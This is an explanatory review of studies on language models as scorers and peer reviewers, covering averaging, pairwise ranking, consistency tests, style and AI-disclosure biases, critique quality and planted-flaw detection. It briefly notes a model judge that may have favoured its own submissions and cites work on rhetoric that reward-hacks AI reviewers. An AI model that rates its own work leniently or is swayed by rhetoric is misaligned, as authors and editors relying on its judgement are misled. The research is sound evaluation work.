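Asking for the same score several times and averaging the results usually helps. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, tested this on 2,780 health and life science articles. In all 16 comparisons, the average of five scores correlated more strongly with the reference judgement than a single score did. The comparisons used two references, the departmental averages and scores that Thelwall had given the articles himself. Thelwall isn't an expert in those fields, but the two references have different weaknesses, so agreement between them is reassuring.

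Averaging repeated scores helps more when the scores vary more. In Thelwall's larger study, Gemma gave 95.7% of articles the same score every time, and averaging five scores raised the correlation by 0.1% to 2%. Gemini gave only 45% of articles the same score every time, and averaging raised the correlation by 8%. These are relative increases, so an 8% gain would turn a correlation of 0.25 into 0.27.

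*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) suggests that averaging repeated scores reflects the model's confidence. If the model gives one article three stars five times, and another three stars three times and four stars twice, their averages are 3.0 and 3.4. Scoring each article only once would probably have given both three stars. Averaging, like the percentiles in Guo's study, recovers distinctions that a coarse scale hides.

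It's less clear what the models base these distinctions on. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) obtained a department's internal ratings for 58 articles and averaged 30 scores per article from each of three models. The averages correlated moderately with the department's ratings, whether the models had the full text or only the title and abstract. They conclude that the models were guessing the scores rather than evaluating the articles.

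An abstract can contain real evidence of quality. The one for the second nap study, for example, mentions that its authors drew lots. But a model that scores papers equally well without the methods and results can't be getting much from them, so its score is no assurance that the research is sound.

The results are similar for longer documents. In *Scoring structured academic documents with large language models*, Thelwall, Kousha and He (2026) had five medium-sized models score 6,010 REF impact case studies, in which universities describe the benefits of their research outside academia. Four of the five models did better than chance when given any single section, even the list of references. The best method gave Gemma 3 only the summary and the details of the impact, and averaged five scores. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.37 with the departmental averages, or 0.55 when the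 researchers compared whole departments.

*Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) found much higher correlations. ChatGPT-4o-mini scored the statements that departments write about their facilities, staff and research culture, and its correlation with expert scores was above 0.7 in 14 of 34 fields. Each statement covers a whole department, so the test doesn't need to use a department's average score as the score for each of its articles. A good result on these statements doesn't mean the model could judge individual papers equally well.

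### Pairwise rankings against direct scores

Pairwise comparison is another way to avoid tied scores, because the model has to choose. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, had GPT-4o-mini compare randomly chosen pairs of ICLR 2024 submissions. They turned the answers into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a strength β and assumes that paper *i* beats paper *j* with probability

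1 / (1 + e^−(β*ᵢ* − β*ⱼ*))

Two papers of equal strength each win half the time, and a paper that is stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. A program finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. It doesn't need a result for every pair, since a paper that beats a strong opponent would probably also beat the papers that opponent has beaten. Zhang and colleagues used less than 2% of the possible pairs among 7,158 papers.

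They then accepted as many papers from the top of the ranking as the conference had accepted, and counted citations:

| Method of selection | Average citations of selected papers |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini, direct ratings | 11.41 |
| Human reviewers | 19.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, pairwise ranking | 20.00 |

Pairwise ranking did far better than direct rating and about as well as the conference. But most direct ratings were 6 or 7, so they hardly distinguished the papers, and these ties may explain part of the gap.

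Citation counts also don't show what the ranking favoured, because a method can pick highly cited papers partly by preferring popular subjects and well-known laboratories. Compared with human reviewers, the ranking selected papers on less novel topics and more papers from prestigious institutions. It accepted 12% of papers on learning theory, compared with 50% for human reviewers, and 56% of papers on robotics, compared with 32%.

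Huang and Zhou found much less benefit when they used human scores as the reference judgement. They compared direct rating with Elo, the chess rating system, which raises a paper's rating after each win and lowers it after each loss, with larger changes for unexpected results. On the 232 papers, direct rating correlated with human scores at 0.422 and Elo at 0.410, so neither was clearly better at ordering papers.

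With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, direct rating rejected only 4.3% of the papers that humans had scored below 6, while Elo rejected 66.4%. Part of this gap comes from how Huang and Zhou rescaled the Elo ratings. Elo ratings have no natural maximum, so they stretched them to run from 1 to 10, which automatically put many papers below 6.

To remove this effect, they gave each method its own pass mark, chosen so that it rejected 59.5% of all 11,513 submissions, the same share that humans had scored below 6. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.112 for direct rating and 0.079 for Elo, a small but statistically significant difference. Direct rating needed three requests per paper and Elo needed 12.5. Even so, rejecting every paper would have been right more often than either method.

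The two studies don't necessarily conflict. GPT-4o-mini's choices between papers may predict future citations better than they predict reviewers' opinions, and Zhang and colleagues' direct ratings contained unusually little detail. Other formats can also perform poorly. In Huang and Zhou's test of a Swiss tournament, which pairs papers with similar records over eight rounds, the ranking's correlation with human scores was only 0.080.

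Pairwise comparison also needs no pass mark. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that this makes it less sensitive to a change of model or prompt, and proposes using it to find borderline papers that need more human reviewers. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) trains a model specifically to make such comparisons. Guo's results indirectly support the claim about sensitivity, because the Opus versions agreed far more on the order of papers than on which ones to accept.

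The percentiles in that study also preserved the order, but they required one extra question per paper. Nobody seems to have tested percentiles against pairwise ranking in a frontier model from late 2026, so it's unclear whether thousands of comparisons would still be worthwhile.

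## Testing whether scores stay the same when they should

When a model's scores differ from human scores, the humans may be wrong. Three checks avoid this problem by comparing the model's scores only with each other.

| Check | Example with the nap paper | What a changed answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The same file and prompt in a new conversation | Random variation between runs |
| Change something irrelevant | The same study in more confident language | A bias for or against that feature |
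| Swap the order | The two nap studies, with the second now shown first | Possibly an order effect |

These three checks can reveal a problem without anyone knowing the right score, but a model can pass them all and still be wrong, like the imaginary judge that ranked articles alphabetically by title. Real models can be consistently wrong too. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 marked 15 handwritten university exams twice, a week apart. The two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.96, and no exam's grade changed, but both sets were more generous than the human grader's.

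### Asking again

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. Voss (2026) reports in *56.5% Score Drift* that GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving 56.5% of papers the same score all ten times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%. Even so, the scores for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model, stayed within one point across all ten runs.

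Voss considers this a failure at a reviewer's most basic task, but ten identical scores is a demanding standard. A model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time would give that score in all ten runs for only 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰). The same model would look much more consistent with two runs per paper, so results from studies with different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

Human reviewers agree with each other far less often. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compared 112,001 pairs of human reviews of the same ICLR papers and found identical scores in 33.9% of them. But each pair comes from two different people, so the mismatched scores reflect differences of opinion as well as inconsistency. A fair comparison would need one person to score a paper twice without remembering the first attempt.

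Whether one point matters depends on how close the paper is to the cut-off. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score of at least 6, and two people have given the nap paper a 5 and a 6. If the model is the third reviewer and gives a 7, the average is 6 and the paper is accepted. If it gives a 6, the average is 5.67 and the paper is rejected. If both people had given the paper a 3, it would be rejected with either score from the model.

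An exam study shows this pattern on a larger scale. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model marked each of 435 exam scripts four times. Only 23 scripts passed in some runs and failed in others, and their average mark was 19.88 out of 40, just below the pass mark of 20.

Conferences can expect more such cases if they use coarse scales. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a calculation by Huang that assumes two reviewers per paper. In it, reducing ICLR 2021's ten-point scores to four levels left 47.2% of papers tied at the cut-off. On the four-level form for ICLR 2027, one point can separate a weak rejection from a weak acceptance.

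### Steady checks and unsteady grades

A judge can be consistent on the parts of an assessment and inconsistent on the whole. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine AI agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. A model judge then went through a list of conditions for each submission, such as whether the reported numbers matched the records of the experiments. To choose the judge, the researchers had two models grade the same 52 submissions four times:

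| Same result in all four runs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Whether the submission passed on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Single checks on the research | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Single checks on integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |

Claude was more consistent on single checks but much less consistent on the overall grade. This can happen because a submission has to pass every check in a group to pass that group. For example, if one judge changes its answers on three of ten checks but always fails the submission on a fourth, its overall verdict is always "fail". Another judge might change its answer on only one check and always pass the submission on the other nine, so its overall verdict changes whenever that one answer does. Lee and colleagues suggest that Claude's inconsistent answers were more often on checks that decided the outcome.

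Strictness also makes a judge look consistent. GPT-6 Astra never passed a submission on both integrity and completeness, so its verdicts on that combination agreed 100% of the time, as would those of a judge that failed every submission.

Lee and colleagues chose GPT-6 Astra for its consistency, but they also compared its grading with the scientists' opinions. Its grading matched all 41 of the scientists' judgements about whether a submission had achieved its goal. It also matched 63.6% of their broader criticisms of scientific quality and impact, counting only criticisms that the list of conditions covered.

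### Changing the AI-use statement

From 2027, every ICLR submission must include a section on how its authors used AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested whether this section affects an AI reviewer's rating. They replaced only the text of this section in 150 submissions, then collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Five were language models. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text.

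The statements ranged from no AI use to a paper produced entirely by AI. One statement between these described an agent that had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step. The table shows how much three of the statements changed the average rating compared with a statement of no AI use. The reviewers gave ratings from 0 to 10 in steps of two, without writing a review first.

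| Reviewer | AI helped with writing | Agent ran the research | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Saying that AI had helped with writing did not significantly change the ratings. Nor did saying it had helped with code or research, which was tested on four reviewers. The agent statement significantly lowered ratings from Jev, Sonnet and Argon, and all six reviewers penalised papers that AI had supposedly produced alone. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash to write a review before rating reduced its largest penalty from 4.12 points to 0.51.

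Each reviewer gave two ratings to every version it received, which shows how much ratings vary by chance. The two ratings differed on average by 0.14 points for Jev and by 0.12 to 0.81 points for the language models. The penalties for using an agent are of a similar size, but chance would raise ratings about as often as it lowered them. The agent statement lowered Sonnet's ratings of 20 papers and raised its ratings of two, which suggests a bias.

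To see whether such penalties would affect decisions, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that a single AI reviewer rated highest. They added the agent statement to one accepted paper at a time and had the reviewer rate it again. A paper can lose its place on a second rating even if nothing has changed, so they subtracted that effect. The statement increased the share of accepted papers that were then rejected by 18 percentage points for Sonnet (95% interval 7 to 33), 16 for Argon (8 to 24) and 13 for Jev (4 to 23).

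For Jev, the researchers also averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by its probability. This finer score fell for 144 of the 150 papers, by 0.44 points on average, and the increase in the rejection rate grew to 77 percentage points because many accepted papers were just above the cut-off. Finer scores helped in Guo's study because they broke ties between papers, but here they also meant that a small bias was enough to turn many acceptances into rejections.

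The statement may be relevant, because a reviewer could reasonably be suspicious of experiments that an agent ran. Leysen and colleagues reply that a suspicious reviewer should examine the evidence, code and data, whereas these reviewers lowered their ratings without checking anything. Their agent statement was more explicit than most real ones, and they tested only one general wording for each level of AI use, so vaguer statements about an agent's work might not lower ratings as much.

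### Changing the writing style

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite, without changing the science, 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of which had been accepted. Two versions imitated native and non-native English, both grammatical, and the other two sounded confident or cautious. Six models then scored each version from 1 to 10.

All six models gave the native and non-native versions nearly the same scores. When the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to style, all three clearly favoured the native versions, so the test could detect a preference.

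All six models scored the confident versions higher than the cautious ones. The second column below shows the standard deviation of each model's scores across ten reviews of the same paper, based on ten papers. The last two columns show the share of papers that scored above 4.5, the cut-off for acceptance, in only one of the two versions.

| Reviewer | Variation between runs | Average score, confident / cautious | Accepted only if confident | Accepted only if cautious |
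|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 3.6 / 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.49 | 4.6 / 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.24 | 4.7 / 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 7.2 / 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.49 | 8.0 / 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.85 | 6.1 / 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

Sonnet's gap of 0.4 points is smaller than its ordinary variation, so no one could detect it from a single paper's scores. Over 504 papers, however, random variation would shift the average difference by only about 0.49 × √2 / √504 = 0.03 points, so the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

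For Gemini 3.5 Flash, most of the changed decisions were probably due to chance. For 11.1% of papers it also accepted only the native version, and for 10.9% only the non-native version, although it had no preference between them. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL clearly preferred the confident versions, but they hardly changed any decisions because they scored almost everything well above the cut-off.

The results of Macharla Vasu and colleagues suggest that models mainly penalise heavy hedging, although the researchers conclude that models reward confident rhetoric. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges, such as "appears", per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher.

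Hedges can also be part of a paper's claims. "Napping may have improved recall" is weaker than "Napping improved recall", and a reviewer could fairly treat them differently. In software comparisons, the rewrites stayed close to the originals in meaning, though the cautious ones scored lowest for factual consistency. Human checks are a useful addition. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), one model edited paragraphs, a second checked the edits, a third rechecked a sample, and the researchers did their own audit.

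A biased model can still be useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest bias towards confident writing, scoring the confident version higher seven times as often as the cautious one. It still told accepted papers from rejected ones with an AUC of 0.71.

### Preference for text written by models

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra judged its own papers as well as those by other agents. It passed 11 of its own 15 submissions for integrity, compared with six by GPT-5.6 Sol, four by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by the other six agents. GPT-6 Astra may have done the most honest work, but it may also have favoured its own papers. The comparison with the scientists' opinions can't show whether it did, because the scientists read only papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

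Model reviewers may favour model-written text. Leysen and colleagues cite *LLM-REVal* (2025), which found that model reviewers rated model-written papers higher than human-written ones, and earlier work in which models favoured their own text, perhaps because it was familiar. They also cite contrary evidence from 2026. Sharma, Joachims and Dean studied real reviews and found that those written with a model's help seemed lenient towards papers written with a model's help, but this leniency disappeared once they accounted for the papers' quality. The apparent leniency could arise if model-assisted reviews were more lenient towards all weak papers and weak papers were more likely to contain model-written text.

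The style experiment suggests that any general preference for model-written text is limited. Claude Opus 5 wrote both the cautious and the confident versions, yet all six models scored the cautious ones below the originals. The higher scores that GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 gave the confident versions are harder to interpret, because they could reflect either the confident style or the fact that a model wrote them.

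Leysen and colleagues mention an experiment in which a model judging research proposals changed its ratings when told that a proposal was its own or another model's. A tester therefore needs to vary the text and the stated author separately.

### Swapping the order

Gemini Pro often reversed its preference when Li, Qin and Liu Sheng swapped the order of two articles, and more recent models have done the same when judging summaries. A reversal doesn't prove that order caused the change, because the model might have changed its answer anyway, so the tester also needs to repeat the question with the order unchanged. If a model changes its choice on 12 of 100 pairs when the order stays the same and on 30 when it is reversed, order probably accounts for about 18 of the 30 changes.

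The conflicting answers can also show whether the model prefers the first or second position. If it chose whichever paper came first in 15 of the 30 conflicts and whichever came second in the other 15, it has no consistent preference for either position. A split of 27 to 3 would show a strong preference. Counting conflicts as ties cancels a preference for position but not one for confident writing, because swapping the papers doesn't change how they are written.

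The figures for recent judges were not measured on academic papers, so anyone who wants a model to compare whole papers should first measure the effect on a sample of them.

### What averaging repairs

A model's score for a paper can be divided into three parts:

score = quality + fixed error + random error

The fixed error is the same every time the model scores a given paper, for example because the model gives lower scores to cautious wording. The random error changes from run to run. Averaging *k* runs divides the variance of the random error by *k* but does not change the fixed error.

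Huang and Zhou's results show how much this matters. When GPT-4o-mini rated 11,513 abstracts three times, the rank correlation between two runs was only 0.363 on average. The model's correlation of 0.204 with human scores, mentioned earlier, is for the average of the three runs. If two runs have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of an average of *k* runs is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

which gives 0.63 for three runs. Dividing 0.204 by the square root of 0.63 gives about 0.26, roughly the correlation with human scores that the model would reach after an unlimited number of runs. Most of its disagreement with the human reviewers was therefore not random variation between runs.

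Averaging also doesn't correct scores that are too high. In a smaller sample of 230 papers, Huang and Zhou averaged scores over up to five runs, turned the averages into verdicts using a pass mark of 6, and compared these with human verdicts. Agreement was barely better than chance, with Cohen's kappa between 0.046 and 0.052 however many runs they averaged.

Biases towards particular styles also remain when several reviews are averaged. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) measured twelve effects of rhetorical style on GPT-5 mini's reviews, first using one review per paper and then using the average of three. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.995.

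Using different models should help more, as long as they make different mistakes. If the errors of eight equally good reviewers have a pairwise correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as that of 8 / (1 + 7*ρ) independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.3, that is about 2.6 reviewers.

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) found a similar loss with up to eight models from different families on 1,404 conference submissions. Individual models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Mueller tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models and discouraging conformity, but none both made the models' judgements independent and improved their combined scores.

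## Testing critiques

A critique contains several criticisms, and each can be right or wrong, important or trivial. Researchers test critiques mainly by asking experts to rate each criticism, or by planting a flaw in a paper and checking whether the model finds it. These methods measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Rating criticisms and planting flaws

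In the second nap study, for example, the researchers drew lots to decide which students would nap. A tester edits the methods section so that the students choose for themselves whether to nap, and two models review the edited paper.

- Model A makes one criticism: a single list of Swahili words can't show that naps help with vocabulary in general.
- Model B makes four. It points out that the students chose their own groups, complains that the paper doesn't give the length of the nap (it does), asks for brain scans and corrects a spelling mistake.

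An expert rating the criticisms would accept model A's only criticism and perhaps one of model B's four. But only model B passes the planted-flaw test.

Ratings show how many of a model's criticisms are worth reading, but little about what the model missed, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real paper. If testers plant a flaw, they know at least one problem the model should find, but this doesn't test whether its other criticisms are sound.

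### Ratings by 45 scientists

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which ran as agents that could open supplementary files, read the authors' code and search the web. The models reviewed each paper as it stood before peer review, and the researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the models couldn't find the published paper or its reviews.

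After rating the criticisms, each scientist picked the best and worst human reviewer of the paper. The table shows averages per paper. Significance runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct criticisms. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct and had the highest significance and enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
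| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models were wrong more often than the top-rated humans, but their correct criticisms were more significant. GPT-5.2 beat the top-rated human by 11.6 points on the combined measure (95% interval 3.0 to 20.3) across the 81 papers with reviews from both. Claude and Gemini were statistically indistinguishable from the top-rated humans, and all three models clearly beat the lowest-rated humans.

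Parts of the design may have helped the models. The prompt required them to support every criticism with quotations, which human reviewers rarely do unprompted. It also limited them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter standard for the models, but it also left them less room for minor points such as typos, which lower the average significance of a reviewer's criticisms.

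The limit also means that the percentages don't show a difference in quantity. The top-rated humans received 544 ratings of "good on all three", and GPT-5.2 received 259. This may be why the scientists were less impressed by GPT-5.2's reviews as a whole, which they judged to match or beat the top-rated human's in only 48.6% of cases. The figures for Claude and Gemini were 32.1% and 30.3%.

A follow-up test suggests that allowing more criticisms doesn't necessarily lower their quality. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, in which a model rates the criticisms. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to 15, it made 7.4 per paper instead of 3.6, and the share rated good rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%. However, the benchmark's ratings seem to be much higher than the scientists'. It rated 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as good, so its percentages are not comparable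 with those in the table.

The scientists' ratings are also noisy. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on whether they were correct in 85.8% of cases. The reported Cohen's kappa of 0.28 implies that they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, because most criticisms are correct. Kim and colleagues prefer a different statistic, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and indicates very good agreement. On significance, the scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time. Random disagreement would tend to shrink the differences between reviewers, so it doesn't undermine GPT-5.2's lead. A bias shared by the scientists could undermine it, and they probably knew which reviews came from models, since the survey asked them to compare AI reviewers with human ones.

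### How much reviewers repeat each other

Having several reviewers is useful partly because they notice different problems. Kim and colleagues paired every criticism of a paper with every criticism by its other reviewers, and counted a match if both made the same objection to the same part of the paper. About 3% of pairs matched when both reviewers were human, 5% when one was a human and the other a model, and 21% when both were models.

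Review length explains part of this gap. If two people make eight criticisms each and share two of them, two of the 64 possible pairs match, or 3%. If two models make four criticisms each and also share two, two of 16 pairs match, or 12.5%. That is still well below 21%, so the models do repeat each other more than people do.

A model made 27.1% of the criticisms in a given human review, and another human made 25.8%, so replacing one human reviewer with one model would only slightly reduce the variety of criticisms. Replacing all the humans would change the feedback much more. Three models together commented on 83.0% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46.3% of the same criticisms. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct.

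PeerReview Bench measures the share of human reviewers' good criticisms that a model also makes. GPT-5.4 made 26.6% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 made 39.0%. Human reviewers make only about a quarter of each other's criticisms, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target, though Kim and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement.

Real reviews are becoming more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports that the overlap between reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. On average, a third review raised 5.46 problems that the first two had not, down from 6.12 in 2026. In those two years, reviews that a detector flagged as model-written overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged ones. That difference is probably too small to explain the whole rise, although the detector may have missed some reviews that models helped to write.

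### What the scientists complained about

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study also wrote comments on the reviews. The researchers sorted 260 comments about the models' weaknesses into 16 categories, and five of these account for almost three quarters of the comments:

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Ignoring what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Demands that are too harsh or outside the paper's scope | 46 |
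| Calling something missing that the paper contains | 37 |
| Repeating the other models' points | 28 |
| Vague or long-winded criticism | 24 |

In an example of the most common weakness, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper didn't give enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the objection irrelevant, because research groups at CERN keep such information internally and nobody expects them to publish it. The criticism would have been reasonable in many other fields.

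Claude Opus 4.5 made a plainer mistake in its review of a paper on air pollution in China. It wrote that the paper hadn't corrected a known bias in its climate models, but the paper gives the correction in an equation and several lines of text. Kim and colleagues attribute the mistake to the amount of material. An agent that reads a paper, its supplementary files and its code can run out of space and replace earlier material with a summary, which may omit the relevant passage.

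Another 132 comments were about strengths. The most common was statistical and methodological rigour (45 comments), followed by inspecting the code (28). One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had checked an equation against the authors' code, and admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes too long. The scientists chose what to mention, so these counts don't show how often each strength or weakness occurs.

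### Claude Opus 4.8 against paid reviewers

King and Worthington found a much larger advantage for a newer model. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on papers before the authors submit them to a journal. The study covers 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. In a survey answered by 74 authors, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high, so these reviews should be a harder standard than ordinary ones.

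Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a prompt written for the task and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources. King and Worthington report that GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area.

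A model that judges other models' reviews may prefer them for bad reasons, and King and Worthington took several precautions:

- The judge and the reviewer came from different companies.
- GPT-5.5 saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.
- GPT-5.5 decided which areas were relevant from the paper alone, before comparing the reviews.
- The researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, to test whether GPT-5.5 was responding to style instead of content.
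- They checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, because a fluent review can be wrong.

In the first overall comparison, GPT-5.5 saw only the two reviews, so it could have rewarded plausible but false criticisms. Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the researchers later repeated the comparison with the full manuscript. GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs, and never preferred the human review in both presentation orders.

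GPT-5.5 and Claude could still favour the same qualities in a review, such as thoroughness, and rewriting the human reviews wouldn't remove that shared preference. The most important check is therefore the judgement of three former journal editors, who also mostly preferred the AI reviews without knowing which were which. But all three judged the same ten pairs, so the human evidence covers very few papers.

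The rapidPeer instructions also favour thoroughness. They tell reviewers to be comprehensive and help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, considers the study a limited demonstration that AI reviews can help improve papers, and thinks publication decisions still need an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews led to better revisions.

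### Why the studies disagree about mistakes

King and Worthington reported that Claude Opus 4.8 made incorrect claims at about a third of the human reviewers' rate. In Kim and colleagues' study, however, all three models were wrong more often than the top-rated human. At least three differences between the studies could explain these results.

How reliable GPT-5.2 looks depends on which human reviewers it is compared with. It was wrong in 13.8% of its criticisms, compared with 7.7% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper and 20.9% for the lowest-rated. King and Worthington used all the human reviews they had, but those reviews were unusually good.

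The studies also define mistakes differently. King and Worthington checked claims against the manuscript. This check would catch Claude's error about the air pollution paper, but not GPT-5.2's complaint about the particle physics paper, because that paper did omit the details. Kim and colleagues attribute many of the incorrect criticisms to a poor grasp of a field's conventions, and only someone who knows those conventions can recognise such errors.

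Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than the models Kim and colleagues tested, and it worked from the manuscript instead of a large collection of files. Nobody has tested the same model under both sets of conditions, so it's unclear how much each difference contributes.

Two smaller comparisons that King and Worthington cite also disagree. Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. Zancanaro and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Two editors, who did not know who or what had written each review, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be right, because a review can be clear, well organised and useful without raising a wide range of points. The greater variety of the human reviews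 at *BMJ Open* also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people repeat each other less than models do.

### How many planted flaws models find

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes SPECS, a set of planted flaws that the organisers of AAAI-26 created to test their review system. A model edited papers from the previous year's conference to introduce 783 flaws of five types. The organisers then compared a review from a single prompt with one from their full system, which examines the paper in five stages, one for each type of flaw, and then combines the results. The table shows how often each review found the planted flaw, and how often the stage responsible for that type of flaw found it.

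| Type of flaw | Single prompt | Responsible stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

Errors of correctness were the easiest to find, and problems with a paper's significance were the hardest. Significance was also the only type for which the final review did worse than the stage responsible for it. That stage found 82 of the 154 flaws, but only 69 made it into the final review, so the system dropped at least 13 when it combined the stages.

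Detection rates vary widely between tests. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had two models insert errors into machine learning papers, producing 713 flawed versions. Each error had to undermine one of the paper's main claims, and the researchers filtered out edits that were too obvious. They then told five models to look for errors and list the most suspicious passages. GPT-5 did best, but its top three passages included the error in only 19.2% of cases, and its top ten in 39.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate for the top ten, 19.8%, even though it had written 448 of the errors.

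Testers choose how hard a planted flaw is to find, so these results don't show that models got much better between FLAWS and SPECS. For the first version of the test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the author inserted mistakes into psychology papers, and the models found nearly all of them. To make the flaws harder to find, the author also deleted text, such as key clauses, and some of the 100 flaws in the final version were quite subtle. In the nap study, for example, a tester might delete the sentence saying whether the people marking the vocabulary test knew who had napped. A reviewer would notice the omission only by knowing that the sentence should be there.

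Few of these tests include human reviewers, so it's hard to tell whether finding 64% of planted flaws is good. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. One experiment can't establish a general rate, but it suggests human reviewers would also miss most planted flaws.

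### The effects of prompts and tools

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a small difference between a number in the abstract and the same number in the text, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. All the preprints appeared after the models' training data ended.

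The researchers gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line set of instructions on what to check. They also tested Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and download papers, and their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models with software for checking mathematics.

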